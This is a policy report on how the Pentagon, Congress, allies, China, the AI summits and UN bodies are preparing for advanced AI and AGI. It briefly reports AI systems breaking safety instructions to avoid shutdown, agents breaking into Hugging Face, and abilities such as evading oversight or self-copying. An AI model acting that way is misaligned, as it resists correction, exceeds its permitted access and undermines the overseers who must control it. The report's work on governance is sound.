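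Such provisions can have large effects. The 2019 act effectively banned the government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The Nunn-Lugar programme, which helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle nuclear weapons, began as a proposed amendment to a defence act.

Provisions can also change with little public notice. Each chamber's armed services committee drafts its own version of the NDAA, and the Senate committee does so in closed meetings. Negotiators from both chambers then agree on a compromise, which members normally accept or reject as a whole. S. 2604 did not become law as a separate bill. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* reported that the compromise text included a revised version, and the NDAA became law on 18 December.

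| | S. 2604, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Subject | AGI | Systems more advanced than any that exist, including any that approach or achieve AGI |
| Definition of AGI | Systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
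| First task | Analyse the path of current AI models towards AGI | Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing advanced AI and reducing its risks |
| Guardrails | Ethical and policy | Ethical, policy and technical |
| Money | Consider new funding methods, such as loan guarantees | Estimate "broad resource requirements" |
| Meetings | No set frequency | At least every three months |

The final version keeps the co-chairs, named members, reporting deadline and expiry date from Rounds's text. Rounds wanted a committee on AGI, but the final version covers any system more advanced than existing ones. This broader scope suits planners who, like speakers at the Capitol roundtable, expect dangerous abilities to arrive one at a time.

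Two of the committee's six tasks concern "advanced or general purpose" AI, which the act does not define. Today's chatbots are already general-purpose systems in the ordinary sense, so a committee short of time could write much of its report about software the Pentagon has already bought rather than about AGI.

The final text is more cautious than the bill. Rounds asked for a strategy for adopting AGI, but Congress asked for a "risk-informed" strategy that also covers governance and oversight. It also asked for an assessment of how humans could override an AI system, although the guardrails have to preserve human decision-making only "to the extent practical". Negotiators left out the loans and government purchase commitments that had interested Rounds. Neither text includes reasons for the changes, so it is unclear whether the negotiators distrusted the term AGI or just wanted a committee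 with a wider remit.

### The steering committee

The Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking civilian, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, its second-ranking officer, co-chair the group. The other named members are the seconds-in-command of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget, and the chief digital and AI officer. These people control money and staff, so if they took a warning about AGI seriously, they could budget for a response, whereas the senators who listened to Mitre would have to pass a law to do so.

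The list leaves out the under secretary for policy, whose office deals with war plans and allies, and the regional commanders who would have to fight with or against more capable systems. The Secretary of Defense can add representatives from any part of the department, so it would be easy to include them.

Under the text in AGORA, the members must first write the policy on advanced AI. They must then forecast the technologies that might lead to AGI, including AI agents, new chip designs and neuromorphic computers, which are modelled on the brain. They must assess what adversaries may do with AI and how advanced systems would affect the department's networks and future commanders. They must also write the adoption strategy and develop defences against hostile use.

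The deputy secretary must send Congress a report on all this by 31 January 2027. The main text must be unclassified and he must publish it, but the act sets no deadline for doing so and allows a classified annex. The committee's legal basis expires on 31 December 2027.

Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress required little else. The committee might meet only three or four times before the report is due. The provision gives it no dedicated staff or budget, so every analyst has to come from another job. Its members are already busy and may send subordinates, who could produce a report that satisfies Congress without addressing the hard disagreements about AGI policy.

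Even so, a legal deadline can help in a department where programmes compete for leaders' attention. Whoever drafts the report will have to ask each armed service what it has prepared. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Pentagon has used similar committees to advance work on software and autonomous systems. They consider the 11 months after the report even more important, when the committee could turn its findings into instructions. Congress set no deadlines for that period, so its members would need to keep asking about progress.

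Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 3 March 2026 and requested a staff briefing within 60 days. His letter, which his office published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), lists six suggested areas of work. He wanted to know whether AI that improves AI research could give one country a lasting lead, how China might sabotage American developers, and whether the United States could detect a secret Chinese data centre from its power use, cooling or chip supplies.

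Banks asked better questions than most hearings produce, and an intelligence agency could start work on several of them immediately. But all six areas on his list concern competition with China, and none covers what the Pentagon should do if an American system escaped control. Because Banks was the member of Congress who asked, the committee could easily spend its few meetings entirely on his list.

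### What has happened since

Basumallik and colleagues reported that, as of 30 June 2026, no public material showed whether the Pentagon had set up the committee by the 1 April deadline or held a meeting. They did not think this was necessarily alarming, since the act does not require the Pentagon to announce either. The Pentagon seems to have made no announcement by late November, two months before the report is due. The committee may be meeting in private, or the Pentagon may not have set it up.

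Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, is by law a member of the committee. He testified to a House armed services subcommittee on 14 May, about six weeks after the deadline, but his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) mentions neither the committee nor AGI. The hearing was about science and technology in general and he does not chair the committee, so the omission doesn't prove that nothing was happening, but it does show what he thought legislators should hear.

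Outsiders have since had less information. In November the Pentagon renamed Stanley's organisation the Super Intelligence Office, following Trump's order on terminology. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that its programmes continue unchanged, so the new name does not mean that the office has taken on superintelligence in the older sense. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's new website names only Stanley and his deputy. Pentagon spokespeople would not describe the office's structure or say who runs Maven, the department's main AI system for command and targeting, which has tens of thousands of users. Because the department withholds even this information, its silence about a planning committee is weak evidence either way.

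Congress could ask the Pentagon whether the committee exists, although relations are strained. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between lawmakers and the Pentagon. A staff briefing like the one Banks requested would normally be private, so it might satisfy him without informing anyone else.

### The push for fast adoption

Three weeks after Section 1535 became law, Hegseth gave the department very different priorities. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, describes three memoranda of 9 January 2026 and a speech three days later. In the strategy memo (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth ordered the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Basumallik and colleagues quote his view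 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its makers and users intend.

Hegseth also told officials to treat obstacles in data sharing, testing and contracting as operational risks. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he set up a team to remove these obstacles. Testing delays new systems, and delays in wartime lead to deaths, but testing is also how an armed force finds out what a model will do. Many of the players in RAND's exercises wanted governments to have more capacity for it.

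On 5 June, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their buying procedures so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers. Companies had already agreed to put their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks, and a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security lists agreements with eight leading AI companies among the administration's achievements.

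The same memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and told him to review it every year as AI systems become more capable. An annual review is a modest but practical way to plan for future systems, because it makes officials revisit a rule before technology makes it obsolete. The directive requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A commander can meet this requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

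Congress gave the department much longer to evaluate AI models. Under another section of the 2026 act, a team has until June 2027 to develop a standard assessment and until January 2028 to apply it to major systems. Basumallik and colleagues note that companies release new frontier models many times a year. They also found that the definition of a major system excludes any system that has fewer than 500 users a year or is still in research or testing. A powerful experimental model used by 50 specialists could therefore be exempt, even though it might be the best available indication of what the rest of the department will use later.

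### How adoption crowds out planning

Stanley testified that AI tools had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. He also said that GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial models, had more than 1.2 million users and had deployed over 60,000 AI agents. It had trained more than 30,000 people, or about one for every 40 users. By September, up to two million people a week were using it, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*.

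An official can present such numbers to Congress, but has no similar numbers to show for a good plan for a system that does not exist. The numbers still need to be read carefully. Stanley says in one place that AI cut targeting times "from days into seconds" and in another that it cut the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. He may have meant different steps in the process, but he does not explain.

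Adoption can displace planning without anyone deciding that it should, because the same small group of officials has to do both. Stanley wants to extend AI tools to more than three million people, and his teams have supported a war. The committee's report is due months later, and it has no users who would complain if it were poor. Funding also favours adoption. The administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, while the steering committee has no budget of its own.

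Staffing also makes it fairly clear that Pentagon leaders paid more attention to adopting AI than to overseeing it. In May the Pentagon launched a 180-day task force to speed up the use of GenAI.mil, and *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* (Collins, 2026) names the two captains who lead it. The office that has overseen responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) cites the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, for that figure. These facts don't show that the push for adoption caused the neglect of oversight, since many government offices have vacancies.

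Supporters of fast adoption can reasonably reply that an armed force that uses AI every day learns where the AI fails, and Mitre himself wanted military operators to experiment with current models. Stanley's plans also provide for future AI in one respect, because the large computing centres he described would let the government train the biggest models on classified data.

How well this prepares the Pentagon depends on how closely later systems resemble today's. Having two million people use the current tools each week is excellent preparation if later systems are faster and more reliable versions of them. But if later systems can act for days without supervision and hide what they are doing, as Kokotajlo fears, the habit of trusting today's tools could be a handicap. Computing centres would help the Pentagon build or run such a system, but would not help a commander decide when to disconnect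 it.

Stanley has publicly addressed one question about later AI systems: whether to slow their development. At an event on 23 September, he called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong approach and said that the United States should stay ahead of China. Most proposals for a slowdown involve an agreement between countries, so he was rejecting a unilateral version that is easier to dismiss.

### The 2027 act

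In the 2027 defence bills, Congress has again paid more attention to systems the Pentagon can use now than to more capable future ones. The House version, which passed by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). The House committee's draft contained both that programme and a framework for deploying models faster (MeriTalk, *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). The Senate committee's version provides for a department-wide system for using AI agents and would allow the Pentagon to create a separate command for autonomous systems (MeriTalk, *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*).

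Incident reporting would help with advanced AI, because odd behaviour in today's agents may be the first evidence of what later ones will do. It would also inform the steering committee, if the Pentagon passed the reports on. Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's bill in July, partly over military action involving Iran. By November, negotiators were working on a final text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

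A more ambitious proposal, North Carolina Republican Pat Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" within the Pentagon's AI office. The initiative would run war games on AGI, write response plans and identify the legal powers and people the department lacks. Within a year, the office would have to draw up a plan for using the findings in military planning, including contingency planning.

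Harrigan tried to solve several of the problems that Basumallik and colleagues later found in Section 1535. At least half of the office's technical staff would need graduate-level education in AI or equivalent experience. The office would have to tell Congress every year how many posts it had filled and explain any missed targets. Harrigan also defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts in a wide variety of fields, including cyber attack, persuasion and self-improvement. This is stricter than Rounds's definition, which mentioned human intelligence but didn't require expertise.

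He also wanted the office to maintain a set of AGI tiers based on the abilities that matter most for security, much as the Federation of American Scientists had suggested. And he revived the Manhattan Project idea in a milder form, asking the Pentagon only to assess whether a single secure project to build AGI would be worthwhile.

Harrigan filed the amendment in June with the House Rules Committee, which decides what the full House may vote on, so filing did not guarantee a vote. MeriTalk's account of the bill that the House passed mentions the incident-reporting programme among its technology provisions but no AGI initiative. The amendment is still evidence that, less than three months after the steering committee was supposed to start, at least one legislator thought it would not be enough.

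### What officers read and study

Most officers encounter new ideas about war at staff colleges, which they usually attend in mid-career, and at war colleges, which prepare them for senior posts. Lecturers assign articles, students write papers and play war games, and the colleges and their presses publish journals that serving officers read and write for. Because contributors normally write in a personal capacity, they can discuss a machine uprising or a Chinese superintelligence without committing the armed forces to anything.

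This route is slow, but it has changed policy before. In the early 1990s the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a small internal think tank, promoted the idea that sensors, computers and precision weapons were causing a revolution in warfare. Officers argued about it in journals and classrooms for years, and by 1996 the Joint Chiefs had built much of it into their vision of future operations. The office had a permanent staff that could spend years on one question, which the steering committee lacks. Hegseth ordered the office disbanded in March 2025 and asked for a plan to rebuild it.

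In an article for the Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson discusses machines more intelligent than people and urges strategists to stop laughing at the idea. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the National Defense University's Institute for National Strategic Studies, focuses more on current policy. It examines Hegseth's strategy and the 2026 act and treats AI as central to national power. Air University, which educates Air Force officers, carried the news report on Hegseth's campaign against delays.

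An officer who read all three would learn that AI may transform war, that it already matters to national power, and that his superiors want it quickly, but he would learn less about how to recognise a system that is becoming dangerous. Three publications are a tiny sample, and journals are a poor guide to what lecturers teach. A fair test would be to count the hours each college spends on advanced AI separately from those spent learning to use a chatbot.

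Harrigan proposed an amendment that would have legally required the Pentagon to teach every general, admiral and senior civil servant in the department about the likely course of AGI development and the difficulty of controlling AI systems. It would have covered more decision-makers than any elective course at a war college could. However, someone would have had to write the course, and the disagreement over when AGI will arrive, or whether it will, would have carried over into the teaching.

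### Britain and NATO

The British government said in its National AI Strategy of September 2021 that it took seriously the long-term risk from AGI that is not aligned with human aims. The Ministry of Defence's AI strategy of June 2022 concentrated on preparing the armed forces to use AI, through better data, more skilled people and closer links with industry. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 recommended building a digital network by 2027 to connect sensors and weapons.

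In January 2025 the House of Commons Defence Committee found a gap between what the Ministry of Defence said about AI and what it was doing, even on these nearer-term goals. The ministry is still sorting out its data, which gives it an obvious reason to put off thinking about superintelligence.

The British defence ministry's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre publishes *Global Strategic Trends*, a study whose 2024 edition looks as far as 2055 and covers AI along with subjects such as climate and population. The government's main experts on frontier models work at the AI Security Institute, which belongs to the science department and cooperates with the defence ministry's laboratory. None of the published British strategies is a plan for AGI like the one Congress ordered, though the ministry may have a secret one.

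NATO needs agreement among its 32 member governments, so its AI policy consists mostly of principles they can all accept. Its 2021 AI strategy, revised in 2024, commits members to lawful, accountable and reliable uses of AI and to better testing. The alliance's science organisation also publishes reports that look about 20 years ahead at technology trends. These reports inform governments but do not commit them to buying or preparing anything.

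NATO can adopt current systems much faster than it can agree on future ones. In 2025 it bought a version of Maven for its military headquarters, about six months after setting out its requirements. Stanley also described a shared digital environment that the United States, NATO and the European Union use to coordinate help for Ukraine. American choices about more capable models will affect allies that depend on American software, so those allies have a practical interest in the steering committee's report. NATO's public strategy does not show whether it has discussed AGI in closed meetings.

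### The Chinese armed forces

Chinese military planners use the term "intelligentised" warfare for fighting in which AI is central to weapons, command and decision-making. China's 2019 defence white paper described it as on the horizon, and Xi Jinping told the party congress in October 2022 to speed up work on unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. Both statements concern AI across the armed forces, and neither gives a date by which China expects AGI or describes how its generals would use it.

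Some Chinese officers have considered more radical change. In a 2017 study, the American researcher Elsa Kania described how Chinese military writers expected a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast for human minds to follow. This could happen without superintelligence, because it requires only machines that react faster than people, which a fairly simple system can do.

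Other Chinese writers worry about more ordinary problems. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied dozens of Chinese journal articles for a 2024 report and found experts who doubted that their armed forces had good enough data, networks and testing, or that commanders could trust the AI systems they were getting. Western military writers have many of the same complaints. Reuters reported later that year that Chinese researchers, some from the army's main research academy, had adapted one of Meta's open models for military intelligence, which suggests that China is also adopting existing models.

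Public evidence about Chinese plans for AGI is thin because the People's Liberation Army does not have to report to an independent legislature or answer questions from someone like Banks. Banks asked in his letter which Chinese officials shape thinking about advanced AI and how they see AGI, which suggests he thought American agencies had not settled even those points. Chinese journals are the most accessible source, but their contributors speak only for themselves and may be trying to impress superiors. They also study American military writing closely, so a Chinese article on AGI may be repeating American ideas.

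## Civilian forums between states: the AI summits and the UN dialogue

Most countries have no company that might build AGI, and their governments have no AGI committee like the Pentagon's. Their officials can still discuss AGI with other governments in two sets of civilian meetings. The first is the AI summits, which began in Britain in November 2023. The host country chooses the subject, so it can change from one year to the next. The second is a newer United Nations process, which is open to every member state and runs under a General Assembly resolution that limits in advance what can be discussed.

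### How the host sets the agenda

The AI summits have no charter, permanent secretariat or fixed membership. A government offers to hold the next one, chooses the title, themes and guests, and writes the first draft of the declaration. Other governments can bargain over the wording, but by then the host has largely decided what the text will be about. Hosts share some of the work. Britain helped South Korea run the second summit, and India co-chaired the third, in Paris, a year before holding its own.

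The British government used this freedom to keep the Bletchley Park summit small and limit it to "frontier AI". It invited about 150 people and divided them among round tables, including one on loss of control and another on unpredictable leaps in capability. The government had put future systems on the programme, whereas Andy Ogles's hearing in Congress kept to existing technology.

Tens of thousands of people attended India's summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The organisers set up seven working groups. One dealt with safe and trusted AI, while others covered subjects such as skills, science and access to computing power. A government could send a large delegation without anyone attending a session on future risks.

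### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

| Summit | Title | Host's main themes | Who endorsed the main text | How the text treats risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Risks of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Warns of possible catastrophic harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation, inclusion | 27 countries and the EU (ministers' statement); not China | Names dangerous abilities, such as evading human oversight |
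| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance | About 60 countries and organisations, including China; not the US or Britain | Briefly praises the safety work of the earlier summits |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | People, planet, progress | 86 countries and two organisations, including the US and China | Calls for secure and trustworthy AI; favours voluntary measures |

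The Bletchley declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, but it required no particular action. Ministers in Seoul listed abilities that could make a model severely dangerous, including the ability to copy itself without human permission. Sixteen companies also promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Each company would say at what level a risk became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

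In Paris the French government moved the emphasis to investment, jobs and public benefit. The US vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and the United States did not sign the final statement. Britain did not sign either, complaining that the text did not address national security enough and was unclear about global governance.

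Both countries came back to sign the New Delhi declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the declaration contained no concrete commitments, only a list of voluntary initiatives, such as pooling AI research capabilities across borders. Its signatories agreed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". A government could agree to that wording without accepting that any future system might be dangerous, which probably made it easier to get the United States to sign.

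AGI came up in New Delhi in a one-hour panel on the last day of the summit. According to Digital Watch's *Artificial General Intelligence and the Future of Responsible Governance* (2026), the moderator, Vinayak Godse, said India had paid too little attention before today's AI arrived and should not repeat the mistake with AGI. One panellist expected AGI in three to seven years. Alexandra Bech Gjørv, who heads the Norwegian research institute Sintef, would not accept a date because she thought the timing depended on spending. She wanted societies to prepare ways of going back to life without the technology, much as European countries prepare for power cuts. The panel had no say in the summit's declaration, which governments negotiated separately.

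### Whether safety lost ground

Critics of the series say that governments dropped safety in favour of investment and publicity. The change is clear in the outcome documents, where governments went from warning of catastrophe to expressing interest in "potential security aspects" in just over two years, while AI models became much more capable.

Company promises changed in a similar way. In Seoul, developers promised to work out when a model would be too dangerous to release. In New Delhi, leading developers offered to share statistics about how people use AI and to test models in more languages. An Indian or Kenyan regulator might well find the New Delhi promises more useful from day to day, but governments would not learn from them when a company considers its own model too dangerous to release.

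The organisers of the later summits can reply that the early agenda neglected most of the world. Speakers at the leaders' session in New Delhi wanted international cooperation to keep AI from concentrating wealth and power in a few nations, according to Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the same summit that a few rich countries or billionaires should not decide AI's future on their own (Digital Watch, *Keynote-António Guterres*, 2026). Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that many countries depend on technology they neither develop nor fully control, and have to choose between proprietary American systems and Chinese models that anyone can download.

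The UN's consultations suggest that governments beyond the two hosts share this preference. Before the UN held its first AI dialogue in July 2026, it asked governments, companies, campaigners and academics for written views. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the ranking is only a rough guide to what each group thinks.

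That explains why the agenda had to grow, but a five-day event for tens of thousands of people has room for new topics without cutting back on future risks. Poorer countries also have a stake in frontier AI, since a model that escaped control in California might not stay there, and they would have less expertise to deal with it. The critics are therefore right about the texts. It is harder to say whether anyone is less safe as a result, because the Bletchley declaration committed its signatories to so little. The Seoul promises were the greater loss, because they had a deadline and a test that outsiders could apply, and no later summit produced an equivalent.

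Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The Swiss foreign ministry outlined its preparations in July 2026 at a meeting that the Global Network Initiative, an alliance for human rights in the technology sector, helped organise. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) says that speakers there wanted a wide range of participants involved from the start. A network of researchers from developing countries plans to publish a report on AI safety in time for the summit. It will cover dangers that tests at the frontier can miss, such as safeguards that fail more easily in languages with little training data. If the Swiss feature that report prominently, delegates may find it easier to treat safety and access as the same problem.

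### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley Park also commissioned a scientific report, which has continued to inform officials about future risks while the summits moved on to other subjects. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) brings together the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has addressed the UN Security Council, chairs the work.

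Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) each nominated someone to the AI report's advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and the independent writers had full discretion over the content. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line. Governments can't strike out findings they dislike from the AI report, but they can ignore them more easily because they never agreed to them. TIME reported that the United States had declined to back the 2026 edition.

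The contributor list in *International AI Safety Report 2026* places the secretariat at the UK AI Security Institute. Britain therefore still has a role in a project that began at its summit, although the writers, not the institute, decide what goes in the report.

The 2026 edition gives no date for AGI but treats three paths to 2030 as plausible. Progress could continue at about its recent pace, slow down (for example, because developers run short of data or electricity), or speed up dramatically, particularly if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. According to the report, existing systems lacked the abilities needed for the worst loss-of-control outcomes but were improving in relevant ones, such as working without supervision. It also notes that experts disagree widely about how likely those outcomes are.

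Three paths are more useful to a planner than one forecast, because the planner can ask what the ministry would do on each. But so wide a range gives officials who would prefer to wait a reason to do so. An annual report also falls behind events. This edition appeared in February, two months before Anthropic announced what Claude Mythos could do and five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

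### Resolution 79/325

The UN process began with the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on technology that member states adopted in September 2024. The compact called for a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. The General Assembly set the rules for both in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

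The preamble states that the resolution and the work of both bodies "are limited to the non‑military domain". An earlier Assembly resolution on military AI similarly excludes civilian AI.

The exclusion of military AI became stricter during negotiations. The second draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) used the phrase "non-military domain" only to describe commitments in the Global Digital Compact. The third draft, of 24 June 2025, "focuses on" non-military AI. By 17 July, a fourth draft had changed "focuses on" to "limited to" and applied the limit to the activities of both new bodies. This change gives delegates grounds to object if another delegate raises military AI, even briefly.

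The clause is in the preamble, not among the numbered paragraphs that contain the Assembly's decisions. Guterres still repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons in his speech opening the first Dialogue, but a government would find it much harder to get a whole session on the subject.

The resolution does not mention AGI or superintelligence, but it does not exclude them from discussions of civilian use. It lists seven subjects for the Dialogue, starting with "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and including human rights, open-source software and gaps in capacity. The Dialogue's stated purpose is to help AI serve the UN's development goals and to close digital divides, but delegates can also use it to discuss loss of control.

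### The Scientific Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. More than 2,600 people applied through an open call, according to the United Nations (2026), and candidates declared any conflicts of interest. The secretary-general then recommended 40 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them.

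The agreement of August 2025 had broken down by February 2026, when the Assembly approved the list of members. AP reported that 117 countries voted in favour and that the United States and Paraguay voted against. The Panel still includes two Americans, as well as two Chinese scientists. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The rules do not bar people who work for AI companies, and one member, Silvio Savarese, is chief scientist at the software company Salesforce. The Panel would know less about frontier models without such people, but their presence makes it easier to criticise. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the first report did not establish the Panel's independence.

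The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published that preliminary report in early July. Its members think that we lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and that the gap between AI's abilities and our methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They cite laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. They also cite a study that found that the length of some software tasks AI agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continued, agents would soon be able to do work that takes a programmer days or weeks.

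AGI and superintelligence get much less attention. The introduction mentions them only as things the term "AI" has sometimes been stretched to include. This is reasonable in a document for 193 governments. A minister who thinks AGI is a fantasy can still consider evidence about agents that ignore instructions, because that evidence doesn't depend on what the system is called.

Ministers face what the Panel calls an evidence dilemma. They need evidence before they act, but may be too late by the time they have it. Most countries, including many rich ones, also lack the expertise to assess frontier models. RAND's players and the Capitol roundtable had reached a similar conclusion about the governments they knew. The International AI Safety Report contains a similar warning about evidence, but Bengio chairs one report and co-chairs the other, so their agreement counts for less than agreement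 between two separate groups would.

The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to agree with every point. The resolution requires the Panel to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. As a result, a diplomat who reads about the lack of reliable control gets no guidance on what to propose next, which the Dialogue is supposed to provide.

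### The first Global Dialogue

The resolution allows the Dialogue to meet for two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York. The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each meeting, one from a developing country and one from a developed one. They choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards, so governments don't negotiate an outcome document.

Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Other published counts of participants range from 2,200 to more than 4,200. The United States took part at a working level. Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke in favour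 of AI adoption and economic growth.

The co-chairs had spent six months consulting and received more than 1,500 written submissions. They settled on four themes:

- AI's opportunities and its social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- Bridging AI divides through skills, access and digital infrastructure
- Safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including how different countries' rules can work together
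- Human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight

A government representative and an outside expert led each thematic session. The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives safety three hours and opportunities two, so the organisers did not neglect safety. But they held the safety and human rights sessions at the same time, so a delegation of one or two people would have had to choose between them or split up.

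The high-level segments for governments lasted three and a half hours. If all 163 delegations had spoken, each would have had about 77 seconds. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) had warned in January against two days of scripted national statements. With so little time, a script is the safest choice for most ministers, and a minute is too short to explore a disagreement about loss of control.

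Guterres came closest to a proposal on advanced AI. He named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his priorities, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute. On the second day, Rebecca Finlay, who co-chaired a session, recalled his call for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying them, according to a United Nations transcript. Such baselines could apply to models that don't exist yet. Someone would still have to write the baselines and get access to the models, and the resolution does not assign either task to the Dialogue.

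### What the co-chairs found agreement on

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out four areas of "emerging convergence" that López and Tammsaar identified in their summary. They saw growing agreement that AI has great promise if governments weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit. They also saw agreement that human rights, especially those of children, need protection and that no government or company can govern AI alone.

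The four areas where the co-chairs thought delegations were coming together do not include AGI or loss of control. The first area mentions risks only in general terms, and the one specific harm that stands out is harm to children. The omission suggests that governments do not agree on AGI or loss of control, though they may have discussed them. The Panel had presented its findings on control to the same audience on the first morning. An official who reads only the four areas would not learn that the UN's own scientists consider reliable control of autonomous systems an unsolved problem.

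### Complaints and replies

Five coalitions of civil-society groups jointly assessed the Dialogue in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They welcomed it as a start but found few opportunities to talk directly with governments, and thought that women and Indigenous peoples were poorly represented. Their requests include that organisers confirm speakers, give two weeks' notice of changes to panels and help people from developing countries obtain visas. They also asked for stronger links with the AI summits, which currently have a separate calendar and separate hosts.

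The day after the Dialogue, 180 people met in Geneva to discuss it. Civil society was the largest group, and government representatives made up barely a tenth. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that participants could not tell how outside contributions shaped the results or how the organisers chose among candidates. They asked for agreed red lines and for developers to be required to keep their systems controllable. The second request is close to the Panel's concern.

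Aneja and Gupta (2026) make a more basic objection in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They argue that researchers and campaigners have already documented many of AI's harms, so another forum for discussing them adds little unless it leads to obligations. The UN can bring people together, but the Dialogue has no power to enforce anything. They also complain that the Dialogue largely left out war and domestic surveillance. The resolution excludes war, so the co-chairs could not have added it, but it does not exclude surveillance by police or other civilian agencies.

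López and Tammsaar answered some of this when they acknowledged to the meeting of 180 that the process had not yet reached everyone, and said that the work ahead included institutional follow-through and deeper regional inclusion. The organisers' broader defence is that countries with advanced AI industries have written most of the existing rules, and that this forum gives every government an equal seat, as the ITU puts it. An equal seat matters to a country that was not invited to Bletchley Park, but it gives that country no power over the AI companies, most of which answer to the US or Chinese government.

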